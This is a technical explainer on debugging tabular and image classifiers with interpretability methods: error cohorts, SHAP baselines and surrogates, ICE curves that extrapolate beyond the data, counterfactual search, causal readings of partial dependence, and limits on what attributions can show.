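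The small number of trees fits this explanation. LightGBM normally starts from the average of the training data and moves each person's score by a small step with every tree, so three trees may not be enough to move many people's scores past the threshold for predicting a high income. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, trained a LightGBM model on an altered version of the same data that was wrong 9.6% of the time. One of their alterations made some high earners easier to identify, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference in error rates is large.

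Counting the two types of error separately would settle the question. Sameki and Nushi (2021), in *Responsible AI dashboard*, do this for a model that predicts whether a house will sell for more than the median price. Its error rate was 11.92% overall, 24.35% for large old houses and 6.35% for large new ones. The model wrongly predicted a low price for 37.2% of the expensive older houses and 2.9% of the expensive newer ones. Most of the errors on older houses were therefore underestimates, and Sameki and Nushi suggest collecting more data on expensive old houses. They also point out that a model can do well on the newer houses by always predicting a high price.

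If the census model rarely predicts a high income, the first fix to try is adding more trees. A developer could reach that conclusion without looking at local explanations.

### From the group to one person

To examine a single case, the developer selects a person from a table that lists correct and incorrect predictions separately. The tool then displays that person's feature attributions, an ICE curve for any chosen feature, and a form for changing the values. Nushi selected a 32-year-old who earned more than $50,000, although the model had predicted less. After a change of age from 32 to 42, with everything else left alone, the model's prediction was correct. (So the model does predict a high income for some inputs.)

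Over the whole dataset, marital status and years of education had the largest attributions. Being married pushed predictions towards a high income, and being divorced, separated, widowed or never married pushed them towards a low one. A developer can investigate a single error by comparing the person's attributions with those of someone the model got right, but the choice of that second person affects what the comparison can show.

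If the second person is a low earner whom the model classified correctly, the two people have the same prediction but different labels. If their attributions are also similar, the model is treating them alike, and the features may not capture what sets them apart. If the second person is a high earner whom the model classified correctly, the labels match but the predictions differ, and the features whose attributions differ most account for the higher score. Comparing all the wrong cases with all the right ones mixes these two comparisons. If the model rarely predicts a high income, most of the wrong cases will be high earners and most of the right ones low earners, so the attributions will differ because the two groups of people differ.

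An ICE curve for age would show the model's predictions between ages 32 and 42. For a sum of decision trees, the curve consists of flat stretches and sudden jumps, so the prediction changes at one or more specific ages. If it changes at 33, this person was close to getting the other prediction. The developer should plot the model's probability instead of its yes/no answer. If the model answers "high income" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the answer just as a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 does.

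The what-if change shows that the model's output for this person depends on age, but not that age caused the error. As with the formula in the previous section, changing a different feature might also have corrected the output. The dependence on age may also be reasonable. If people with otherwise identical features usually earn more at 42 than at 32, a good model should give the younger person a lower score, and it will misclassify some well-paid 32-year-olds. Nushi presents the change as a sensitivity analysis that helps people understand the model, and notes that many of these features can't be changed in real life.

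A developer who suspects that the model relies too much on age can test this on more people. They can change the age of everyone in the cohort who is about 32 and count how many wrong predictions become right and how many right ones become wrong. They can then compare the actual incomes of similar people at the two ages to see whether the model's response to age matches the data.

### Attributions computed on a surrogate

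Some explanation methods train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original model's outputs, and explain the surrogate instead of the original. LIME fits a surrogate near one input, while a global surrogate covers the whole dataset.

In the 2021 tool, the user's choice of explainer determines whether the attributions describe the model itself or a surrogate. The user computes them beforehand with an explainer from the Interpret-Community package and passes them to the tool with the model. The later dashboard takes its attributions from the InterpretML package. Microsoft's overview of the dashboard doesn't specify whether these describe the model itself or a surrogate, and neither does *Visualizations*, Interpret-Community's guide to the attribution and ICE plots. A developer should therefore find out which explainer produced the attributions before relying on them.

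If the explainer fitted a surrogate g to the model f, the attributions describe g and can be badly wrong about f wherever the two disagree. The formula from the previous section gives an extreme example:

f(x) = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + 10·x2·[x3 ≥ 0]

If the surrogate has to be additive, meaning it sums a separate function of each feature, the best fit is g(x) = 0.2·x1, because the effects of x2 and x3 cancel on average. For the input (0.5, 0.8, 0.2), SHAP gives attributions of 0.1, 0 and 0 on the surrogate, but 0.1, 2 and 2 on the model itself.

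This surrogate imitates the model so poorly that anyone who measured the fit would reject it. A surrogate that fits well overall but poorly within the error cohort is harder to detect. If it agrees with the model on 98% of people, all the disagreements could fall in a cohort with 4% of the data, where it would match the model only half the time. The developer should measure agreement within the cohort and compare f(x) with g(x) for the person in question.

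ICE curves and what-if changes don't have this problem if the tool runs the original model to produce them. The same screen could then show an attribution of zero for age and a prediction that flips when age changes. The what-if result is then better evidence of how the model responds. The conflict is a good reason to check for a surrogate, but it doesn't prove there is one, because even correct SHAP values can be zero for a feature when changing it would flip the prediction, depending on the baseline.

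### The dashboard and its maintenance

Microsoft built Error Analysis into a larger toolkit, the Responsible AI dashboard, in December 2021. A developer can define a cohort once and examine it with several components:

| Component | What it adds |
|---|---|
| error analysis | the error tree and heatmap |
| model overview and fairness | performance and predictions compared across groups |
| data analysis | how features and labels are distributed in a cohort |
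| interpretability | attributions for the whole model or for one case |
| counterfactuals and what-if | changes to one input, chosen by the developer or found by search |
| causal analysis | estimated effects of a change on the real outcome |

One of the last two components shows how the model's prediction changes when a person's data is changed. If adding two years of education raises the predicted income, it doesn't follow that two more years of school would have raised the person's actual income. The other, the causal component, tries to estimate that effect from historical data. According to Microsoft's overview, the dashboard supports only tabular data and models in the format of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. Microsoft recommends cutting the data to 5,000 cases or fewer.

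The toolkit was still available in spring 2026 but received little maintenance. depscope.dev, a site that tracks software packages, dates the latest release of its main package to July 8, 2024, and a record from about 22 months later lists nothing newer. That release only works with versions of pandas, the standard Python library for tables, older than 2.0, which came out in 2023. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *responsible-ai-toolbox by microsoft* dated the last code change to four weeks earlier but rated the project's responsiveness as "Inactive". Microsoft hasn't marked the package as deprecated. In March 2025, when Microsoft retired the explanations tab of another Azure product, a moderator on its support forum told users to move to the dashboard (*AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*, 2025).

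### Planted defects that data scientists missed

Even a faithful explanation helps only if the person reading it notices what is wrong. Kaur and colleagues studied this with the Adult data. They interviewed six data scientists about problems they often met in their work. They then built these problems into the data or into a set of questions, and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work through them.

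Five of the 11 participants used SHAP plots of a LightGBM model. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which sums a separate curve for each feature, so a person can read the whole model from its plots. The models were almost equally accurate, at 90.4% for LightGBM and 90.7% for the GAM. Everyone had a printed tutorial on their tool.

| Problem | How the study included it | Participants who identified it |
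|---|---|---|
| badly filled-in missing values | age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." listed separately | 1 of 11 |
| redundant features | education included both as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| arbitrary categories | weekly working hours cut into four bands | 3 of 11 |
| changes over time | a question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
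| too few cases for debugging | a request for improvements based on explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants identified an average of only 2.5 of the six problems, even under generous scoring that counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. The two problems that most people identified were that the 1994 data is out of date and that 20 errors are a small sample. A data scientist would know both from general experience, without having to spot something odd in a plot. Participants identified the four defects in the data itself 11 times out of a possible 44.

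The team had created the defect in the age column by giving many high earners the age of 38. The model therefore learned to predict a high income at that age, and the plots had a spike there. The spike accurately reflected the model's predictions, so to see it as a fault, someone had to ask why people of 38 should earn more than people of 37 or 39. One participant who had noticed the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." An ICE curve for age would probably have had the same spike, but a what-if change from 32 to 42 would have missed it.

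Participants were fairly confident throughout. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 5.6 for how well they understood the plots and 5.0 for how reasonable the explanations were. Their average confidence fell below 5 on only one question, which asked them to improve the model using 20 misclassified cases. Most participants recognised that they couldn't do this effectively, which is sensible given so few local explanations.

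Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, again using either SHAP or the GAM. About half saw the real plots, and the rest saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The false plots lowered people's confidence in the model but not in the explanations. They did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for deployment or how many people voiced suspicions.

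Across all conditions, about two-thirds of participants favoured deploying the model, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% rated it as not ready. Yet only 5.6% accurately described the axis that shows the scores in a local explanation, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. Many thought the scores were labels or predictions. People with more machine-learning experience tended to read the plots more accurately and to have less confidence in the explanations and the model. The study calls these links with confidence strong, but the correlations are small (−0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model).

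Many people in the study trusted plots they couldn't read. GAM users read their plots more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding, although the two groups were also looking at different models. Everyone in both parts of the study used a tool, so the results can't show whether people were better or worse off with the plots than with the raw data.

A later paper, *InstaSHAP* (2025), offers a way to check whether the SHAP values were part of the problem. It recommends training a GAM on the same data as the original model. If the GAM easily matches the original model's accuracy, SHAP explanations can generally be trusted on that dataset; otherwise, the developer should be wary of them. The census data passes this test, since the GAM was slightly more accurate than LightGBM. The difficulty therefore probably lay mainly in reading the plots and questioning what they showed.

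### Error trees for images

An error tree needs columns to split on, such as age or education, but an image has only pixels. Singla and colleagues built a tool called Barlow that uses a second neural network to produce the columns. They run every image through this network and record how strongly each unit in a late layer responds. They chose a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because people can more easily recognise what the units of such a network respond to. To interpret a unit, a developer looks at the images that activate it most, heat maps over those images, and copies altered to activate it even more. For each class of image, Barlow keeps the 20 units most informative about errors and fits a tree with at most three levels.

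In one example, a standard image classifier was wrong about 30.85% of the images labelled as purses. One unit of the second network seemed to respond to buckles, and among the images where its activation was low, the error rate was 41.79%. This leaf contained 64.09% of the errors, which implies that it held about 47% of the purse images and that the error rate for the rest was about 21%.

The example shows that errors are more common when the buckle unit's activation is low, but not that the missing buckle causes them. The unit belongs to the second network, so it describes a feature of the image that the classifier may not use. Purses without a visible buckle might be harder to recognise for another reason, such as an unusual angle. Editing the buckles out of images that the classifier gets right, and then running it again, would test this. Singla and colleagues also searched the classifier's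 training images, because ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class and only 50 for validation. The leaves would therefore need to be confirmed on images that the classifier hasn't seen.

Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each tried the method on two groups of images. All could describe the feature behind at least one group, and ten could describe it for both. When asked how they would reduce the errors, they most often proposed collecting more data. The study didn't test whether these proposals would have worked.

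*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) gives the columns names from the start. It uses OpenAI's GPT to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as colour, clutter and sharpness, and then to assign each image a value for every attribute. Instead of growing a tree, it goes through all combinations of values that at least 10 images share, and counts a combination as an error group if the model's performance on it is more than 0.2 below its overall performance. On photographs of five kinds of bear, this produced 1,086 error groups, each defined by three attributes, for a network called ResNet18. One group contained white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the network had trouble telling apart from polar bears.

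Chance is again a problem with such small groups. ResNet18 was 78% accurate on separate test images. If it was equally accurate on the images in the search and its errors fell at random, a group of 10 images would still qualify as an error group about 5% of the time. Many of the groups must also overlap, so the 1,086 groups can't be counted as separate faults.

Chen, Zhao and Xu also compared error groups across models, which can give a hint about the cause of the errors. Among four models that locate cars and pedestrians in street scenes, the worst tenth of the groups overlapped by 86% on average. Among three classifiers of bears, the overlap was 31%. They conclude that the street-scene errors probably come from difficult images, while the bear errors depend more on each model's training data. But models trained on the same flawed data could also share errors, so a large overlap doesn't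 rule out a fault in the data.

They then tested a repair by adding 500 training images to ResNet18's original set, giving priority to images from the groups with the lowest accuracy. On test images that were not used in the search, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, averaged over five runs. Adding 500 random images instead raised it to 81.7%, so more than half of the improvement could have come from extra data of any kind. Choosing the images by error group added about 2.2 percentage points.

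## Wine scores and an empty region: perturbed inputs unlike any real data

When Nushi changed only a person's age, from 32 to 42, the altered record still described a plausible person. Some other single changes produce implausible records. In a medical dataset with columns for sex and pregnancy, for example, changing only the sex of a pregnant woman creates a pregnant man. A model will still return an output for such an input, and an ICE curve will include it without warning. Goldstein and colleagues show how this happens in two examples, one with simulated data and one with data on real wines.

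### A curve that rises where there is no data

For the simulated example, Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 points from a short formula:

y = 10·x1² + [x2 ≥ 0] + noise

Both features lie between −1 and 1, and the noise is small (standard deviation 0.1). The points are spread evenly over every quadrant except the one where both features are positive, which is empty. Goldstein and colleagues then trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and drew its ICE curves for x1.

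Every training point with a positive x2 has a negative x1, but the ICE curves for these points continue into positive x1, where they rise roughly in proportion to x1². Someone who saw only the curves might think the data contained this pattern.

The rise depends on the order in which the trees split the data. Suppose a tree splits off the large values of x1 first. All the training points in that branch have a negative x2, but the branch applies to any x2, so the tree gives the input (0.8, 0.5) an output of about 10 × 0.8² = 6.4. Another tree might split at x2 = 0 first. Its branch for positive x2 contains only points with a negative x1, so for positive x1 its output stays at the value of the leaf with the largest x1 values, about 1. The forest averages trees of both kinds, and neither kind reaches 7.4, the formula's value for this input.

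The data give no reason to trust the formula's value over the forest's. A formula with an extra term of −20·x1, applied only when both features are positive, would have produced the same 1,000 points, but the true value at (0.8, 0.5) would then be −8.6. The ICE curve accurately shows the forest's output in the empty region, but there are no data there to check whether that output is right. Goldstein and colleagues add that other algorithms will probably extrapolate differently.

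### The upturn in the wine scores

The real example uses about 5,000 white wines from the vinho verde region of Portugal. Three tasters rated each wine blind on a scale from 1 to 10, and a small neural network predicted the median score from 11 chemical measurements. Its R² on its training data was about 0.37, so it left most of the variation in the scores unexplained.

On average, the predicted score rises steadily with pH (a higher pH means a less acidic wine). The ICE curves for high-alcohol wines mostly follow this trend. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted score falls as pH increases from low values, then turns upward at high pH. The data has no low-alcohol wines in the pH range where these curves turn upward. Goldstein and colleagues think the network is probably extending the trend of the high-alcohol wines. This is plausible because the network has only three hidden units and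 must use the same few parameters for both kinds of wine.

Suppose the network gives one of the low-alcohol wines too low a score. Its ICE curve dips in the middle and turns up at higher pH, but the upturn isn't based on any low-alcohol wine, so it gives a developer little reason to blame the dip for the error. Removing the upturn wouldn't correct any prediction in this dataset. The upturn would help explain an error if a faulty pH meter reported a high value for a low-alcohol wine, because the network would then be extrapolating on the input it was given.

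The part of the curve supported by data also calls for some caution. Goldstein and colleagues tested whether a network of this kind would show similar curves if pH didn't interact with the other measurements. They generated 19 artificial datasets without such an interaction, trained a network on each, and placed the real ICE plot among the 19 others. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, the interaction is significant at the 5% level. The real plot was easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones, so they call the evidence for an interaction modest. The trained network responds to pH differently for the two kinds of wine, but real tasters may not.

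### Correlated features and flexible models

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, attribute the problem to correlated features and flexible models. If two features rise and fall together, the data has few or no cases in which one is high and the other low. An ICE curve varies one feature while holding the other fixed, so it extends into that gap. This does no harm for a linear model, because the curve has the same slope everywhere. But a flexible model's predictions in the gap can be unrelated to its predictions near the data.

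They demonstrated this with data in which y equals x1 plus a little noise, and x2 has no effect on y but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They trained random forests on 200 points at a time and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The forests' output varied almost only with x1 near the data but also with x2 away from it, so the ICE curves made x2 look more relevant than it was. Neural networks failed differently, with predictions away from the data that varied widely from one trained network to the next.

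Because of this difference, retraining on resampled data and redrawing a suspicious curve is a better check for a neural network than for a forest. The neural network's new curve will often look different, which should expose an unstable extrapolation, but a retrained forest may reproduce the same misleading curve.

Keeping each feature within its usual range also isn't enough. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, recommends interpreting these plots only within the bounds of the observed data. In Goldstein's simulation, 0.8 is a common value for x1 and 0.5 is a common value for x2, but the two don't occur together, and checking one feature at a time would not reveal that.

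### SHAP values that depend on the empty region

SHAP also runs the model on altered inputs, because it has to replace the features it doesn't hold fixed. The usual software uses a marginal baseline, which takes the replacements from the whole dataset, whereas a conditional baseline takes them only from cases consistent with the fixed features.

The input (−0.5, 0.5) is an ordinary point in Goldstein's simulation. To calculate v(S) for x2 alone with a marginal baseline, SHAP keeps x2 at 0.5 and takes x1 from each record in turn. A third of the records have a positive x1, so a third of the altered inputs land in the empty region.

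The effect of this can be large. Imagine two models that follow the formula exactly wherever there is data. In the empty region, model A continues to follow it, while model B returns 1 everywhere, like a tree that splits on x2 first. The two models agree on every input that could have come from this data, yet their SHAP values for (−0.5, 0.5) differ:

| Model | Baseline | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 |
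|---|---|---|---|
| A | marginal | −0.83 | 0.67 |
| B | marginal | −0.28 | 0.11 |
| A or B | conditional | −0.75 | 0.58 |

Each row adds up to −0.17, the difference between the prediction of 3.5 and the baseline average of about 3.67. With the marginal baseline, x2 gets six times as much credit in model A as in model B, entirely because of how the models behave on inputs that never occur. The conditional baseline avoids those inputs and gives both models the same attributions. A developer who wants to know why a real case went wrong would probably prefer the conditional baseline here, but conditional baselines also have a drawback.

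### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare the two baselines in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, calling them interventional (marginal) and observational (conditional). They argue that neither is right in general. A marginal baseline is "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses, while a conditional baseline is "true to the data" because it accounts for correlations between features and spreads credit among those that carry the same information.

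A linear model makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose f(x) = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, each feature has a mean of zero, and the input is (1, 1, 1). With a marginal baseline, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3, the same as the coefficients. If x2 and x3 are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional attributions are 1, 2.45 and 2.55. Because x2 and x3 predict each other well, they get nearly equal credit even though the model gives x3 more weight.

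A conditional baseline can even give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, without using body mass index (BMI). The marginal attribution to BMI was zero, which is correct for a description of the model, but the conditional attribution was nonzero because BMI is correlated with waist circumference and other features.

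They then tried a case for each baseline. For the marginal one, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from marginal attributions. But this result is almost guaranteed. In a linear model, the marginal attribution is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature is set to its average.

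For the conditional baseline, they used the activity of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso model, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attributions. A researcher looking for genes to test in the laboratory doesn't mind if some candidates are missing from the model.

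Debugging usually resembles the loan case more than the gene case. Correcting faulty BMI values won't change any predictions if the model doesn't use BMI, so an attribution to BMI would send the developer to the wrong column. A marginal baseline is therefore better for finding out what an output depends on, as long as the result doesn't come mostly from unrealistic inputs. A conditional baseline is more useful when the developer suspects that an excluded variable is involved. If an income model has no column for sex but makes more errors for women, a conditional attribution to sex would show that other features carry information about it. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis could also show this.

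*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of baseline as a source of controversy.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to mark the observed value on each ICE curve with a dot, which takes no extra computation. Goldstein and colleagues do this in the simulated example and colour the curves by the sign of x2. The curves for positive x2 have no dots to the right of zero, so the empty region is obvious. Each curve has only one dot, so a developer investigating one error needs to plot the curves of similar cases too. Colour can show a gap that involves two features, but with 11 measurements per wine, a gap could involve four or five of them and stay hidden.

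Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing the curve as a solid line only over the range of values realistic given the other features. They could calculate this range exactly in their simulation because they knew the distribution of the features. With real data, a developer has to estimate which pH values are plausible for a wine with these ten other measurements, which is difficult when few wines resemble it. Hooker and Mentch also warn against averaging only the solid parts to get a safer partial dependence plot. The average at high pH would then cover mostly high-alcohol wines, so an effect of alcohol could look like an effect of pH.

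Conditional baselines for SHAP require the same kind of estimate for every subset of features. Chen and colleagues list several ways to make it, such as assuming a normal distribution or training a neural network to generate the missing values. If the estimate is poor, the attributions will be too, and calculating them may still involve unrealistic inputs. The process can also be slow. Even for a linear model of the gene data, with a normal distribution assumed, the main calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop. Chen and colleagues got similarly good results in seconds by training an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight among correlated genes, and using marginal attributions.

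Another way to avoid altered inputs is to remove or scramble a feature in the training data and retrain the model. Hooker and Mentch did this with hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high when they scrambled it for the existing model, but low when they retrained the model on the scrambled data. The retrained model could presumably get much the same information from the other features. Retraining shows how much the task depends on temperature, but it can't explain an error of the original model because it produces a different model.

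### Searching for the nearest change

Counterfactual search picks the altered input automatically. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people affected by automated decisions, such as a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would have led to an approval. Given an input x and a desired output y′, the method looks for the x′ that minimises

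λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises outputs that miss the target, and d measures how far x′ is from the original input. The search starts from random values and increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. For d, Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature k's values from their own median. Dividing by it means that a change counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Using absolute differences instead of squares favours changes to only a few features.

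In one of their examples, a small neural network predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average (GPA), their score on the entrance exam and their race. The network gave one Black student a predicted grade of −0.77, where 0 is the average. They searched for the nearest input with an average prediction, using three distances:

| | GPA | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
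| original student | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| squared distance in raw units | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| squared distance scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| absolute distance scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

In raw units, raising the GPA by two points seems like a smaller change than raising the exam score by five, even though the resulting GPA of 5.3 is off the usual scale. For another student, the same distance measure produced a GPA of −1.6. The search had moved outside the range of the data, and scaling the features fixed this.

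Race changes under all three distances, so the prediction for this student did depend on race, which is useful evidence of a fault in the model. The search left race unchanged for the white students, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant to those students' predictions, because a counterfactual example describes only some of the features that an output depends on.

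An invented wine shows exactly how the scaling determines the answer. The network predicts 5.4, but the tasters gave the wine a 6. Near this wine, the predicted score rises by 2 for each unit of pH and by 0.5 for each percentage point of alcohol. The prediction needs to rise by 0.6. With absolute distances, the cheapest way to get there changes only one feature:

| Change | Distance in raw units | Distance in MADs |
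|---|---|---|
| raise pH by 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| raise alcohol by 1.2 points | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The last column assumes a MAD of 0.1 for pH and 0.8 for alcohol. The nearest change is to pH in raw units and to alcohol after scaling. Changing the units can have the same effect as scaling. If the file recorded alcohol as a fraction instead of a percentage, the raw distance for alcohol would drop from 1.2 to 0.012, and alcohol would be nearest in both columns. The model and the wine are identical in every case, so whether the low score is attributed to pH or to alcohol depends partly on how distance is measured.

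One way to reduce this dependence is to ask for several different changes. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE, which searches for k counterfactual examples c_1 to c_k at once by minimising

(1/k)·Σ loss(f(c_i), y′) + (λ1/k)·Σ dist(c_i, x) − λ2·det(K)

The loss term falls to zero once an example is safely past the decision threshold, so it does not push the example to an extreme. The middle term keeps the examples near the original. The last term rewards diversity. K is a table with an entry of 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of examples, and det(K) is its determinant. For two examples a distance d apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is zero when they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and approaches 1 as they move apart. Greater diversity usually requires larger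 changes.

An example also has to be feasible. Besides the distance term, DiCE lets the user limit how far each feature can change or list the features that may change. After the search, it can undo small changes to numerical features if the prediction stays on the desired side. Mothilal and colleagues also propose filtering out examples that violate known causal rules, such as a higher degree combined with a lower age. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on the same objective and adds expert knowledge.

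Without such restrictions, the results can be strange. Mothilal and colleagues applied DiCE to a census model that predicted a low income for a single 22-year-old woman with a high school education. One suggestion was to become a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. Another kept her at 22 but gave her a professional degree, a husband and a 57-hour week. The researchers suspect that marriage appears in these examples because married people in the data earn more.

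Mothilal and colleagues point out that counterfactual examples are always truthful about the model because they show its actual outputs. This is an advantage over a surrogate, but an actual output can still be an extrapolation. Hooker and Mentch suggest that counterfactual methods may share the problems of ICE curves, though they didn't test this. A developer can at least look for real cases near each counterfactual example and check whether the model was right about them, though this again requires choosing a distance to define "near".

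Wachter and colleagues defend changing features independently when checking a record for mistakes, which is useful in debugging. It is reasonable to assume that a typing error in one field doesn't alter the others, so a faulty record may well contain an unlikely combination of values. The assumption is much less reasonable for changes that someone makes in the real world.

### Changing an input and changing the world

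A winemaker can't raise the pH of a wine and keep everything else fixed. Using less citric acid, for example, would raise the pH, but citric acid is also one of the network's 11 inputs. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) distinguishes two effects of changing a feature. An ICE curve shows the natural direct effect, which is how the prediction changes when all the other features keep their original values. The total effect also includes the effects of any other features that change as a result, and calculating it requires a causal model of how the features influence one another.

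Both effects concern the model's output. Whether the tasters would like the altered wine better is a further question, and an ICE curve can answer it only under strong conditions. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from the observation that the formula for partial dependence is the same as a standard formula in causal inference, the back-door adjustment. If X is the feature of interest and Z stands for the other features, the two are:

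partial dependence at t = average over Z of f(t, Z)

average outcome if X were set to t = average over Z of E[Y | X = t, Z]

The only difference is that the model f replaces the true average outcome among cases with those features. *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, a chapter of an online book, lists Zhao and Hastie's three requirements for reading the plot causally: a model that closely approximates the real relationship, enough knowledge of the subject to justify the causal assumptions, and a plot to display the result.

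The main causal assumption is that Z contains enough to rule out a common cause of X and the outcome. If better vineyards produce wines with a higher pH, and the data doesn't identify the vineyard, the curve for pH will include some of the vineyard's effect. Z must not contain consequences of X, because holding them fixed removes part of X's effect. The data must also include cases with X near t for the relevant values of Z, a requirement that the upturn for low-alcohol wines doesn't meet.

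When these conditions hold, partial dependence gives the average effect over everyone. A single ICE curve gives the average outcome among cases that have the same values for the other features, which may differ from what would happen to a particular person.

A clinical trial comes closer to meeting the conditions than wine scores do. Goldstein and colleagues modelled the depression scores of 156 patients after 15 weeks of either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine, using 37 facts about each patient. They drew an ICE curve from one treatment to the other for every patient. The average curve was flat, but individual predictions changed by up to 3 points in either direction, a clinically important amount. The model generally predicted better scores with therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried patients. In the test with 19 artificial plots, the real one was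 clearly identifiable. If the trial assigned treatments at random, as such trials usually do, then nothing influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and similar patients received both treatments. The accuracy of the curves then depends mostly on how well the model fits. Its R² was about 0.40 on its training data, so the curves are a rough guide at best for a single patient.

The requirement of a good fit is a particular problem when investigating errors. By definition, the model does worse on an error cohort than elsewhere, so the cohort's ICE curves are the least suited to a causal reading. They can still show what the wrong predictions depend on.

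## Models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour

An attribution can mislead a developer even when the method calculates it exactly and every altered input is realistic. For example, the model f(x) = x² − x has a single feature and returns 0 at x = 1. Its average output over a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1 is 1/3. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the baseline average, so the attribution to x is −1/3.

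Suppose the recorded outcome is 0.1, so the prediction is a little too low. Raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, and lowering x to 0.9 lowers it to −0.09. A developer who sees the negative attribution might conclude the opposite, that a smaller x would raise the output.

The attribution is still correct. The model's output averages 5/6 over the negative half of the baseline and −1/6 over the positive half, so an input of 1 gives a lower output than the baseline does on average. But the attribution compares this input with the whole baseline, and the developer wants to know what a small change to the input would do.

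A second model, g(x) = (1 − x)/3, has the same attribution and responds to small changes in the opposite direction:

| | x² − x | (1 − x)/3 |
|---|---|---|
| output at x = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| average output over the baseline | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| attribution to x | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| output at x = 1.1 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

The first three rows alone don't show which way the output would move. Integrated gradients, averaged over the same baseline, also gives −1/3 for both models, because the slopes along a path add up to the difference between the outputs at its ends.

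Such mismatches are common even among very simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues study the family f(x) = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2 and the baseline above, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 2a/3 − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 1.5, which happens about 24% of the time. For baselines that are centred on zero and have more of their weight near the ends, they prove that the signs differ more than a quarter of the time for every n ≥ 2.

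### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues' main result covers all attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, whenever a model sums a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough, but LIME and the plain gradient don't. The proof for SHAP assumes a marginal baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional baselines but leave it to future work.

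The theorem also needs two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary on both sides of its current value, and part of the baseline lies outside the small range the developer is asking about. A single training example outside that range is enough.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models can't.

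Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any number φ, some model in the class has exactly that behaviour and attribution φ. The proof builds a model that follows the chosen behaviour near the input and continues as a straight line outside that range, then adjusts the line's slope until the baseline average makes the attribution equal φ.

This invented example has one feature, an input of x = 0 and the same even baseline from −1 to 1. The developer wants to know what happens when x moves by up to 0.2 in either direction.

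| Value of x | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| below −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| from −0.2 to 0.2 | x | −x |
| above 0.2 | 0.2 − 2.5·(x − 0.2) | −0.2 − 2.5·(x − 0.2) |

Both models return 0 for this input and average −0.4 over the baseline, so both have an attribution of 0.4. Increasing x slightly raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B. Replacing −2.5 with 2.5 in both models would change the attribution to −0.4 without changing either model's output for x between −0.2 and 0.2. The attribution depends on what the model does far from the input, which is irrelevant to the developer's question.

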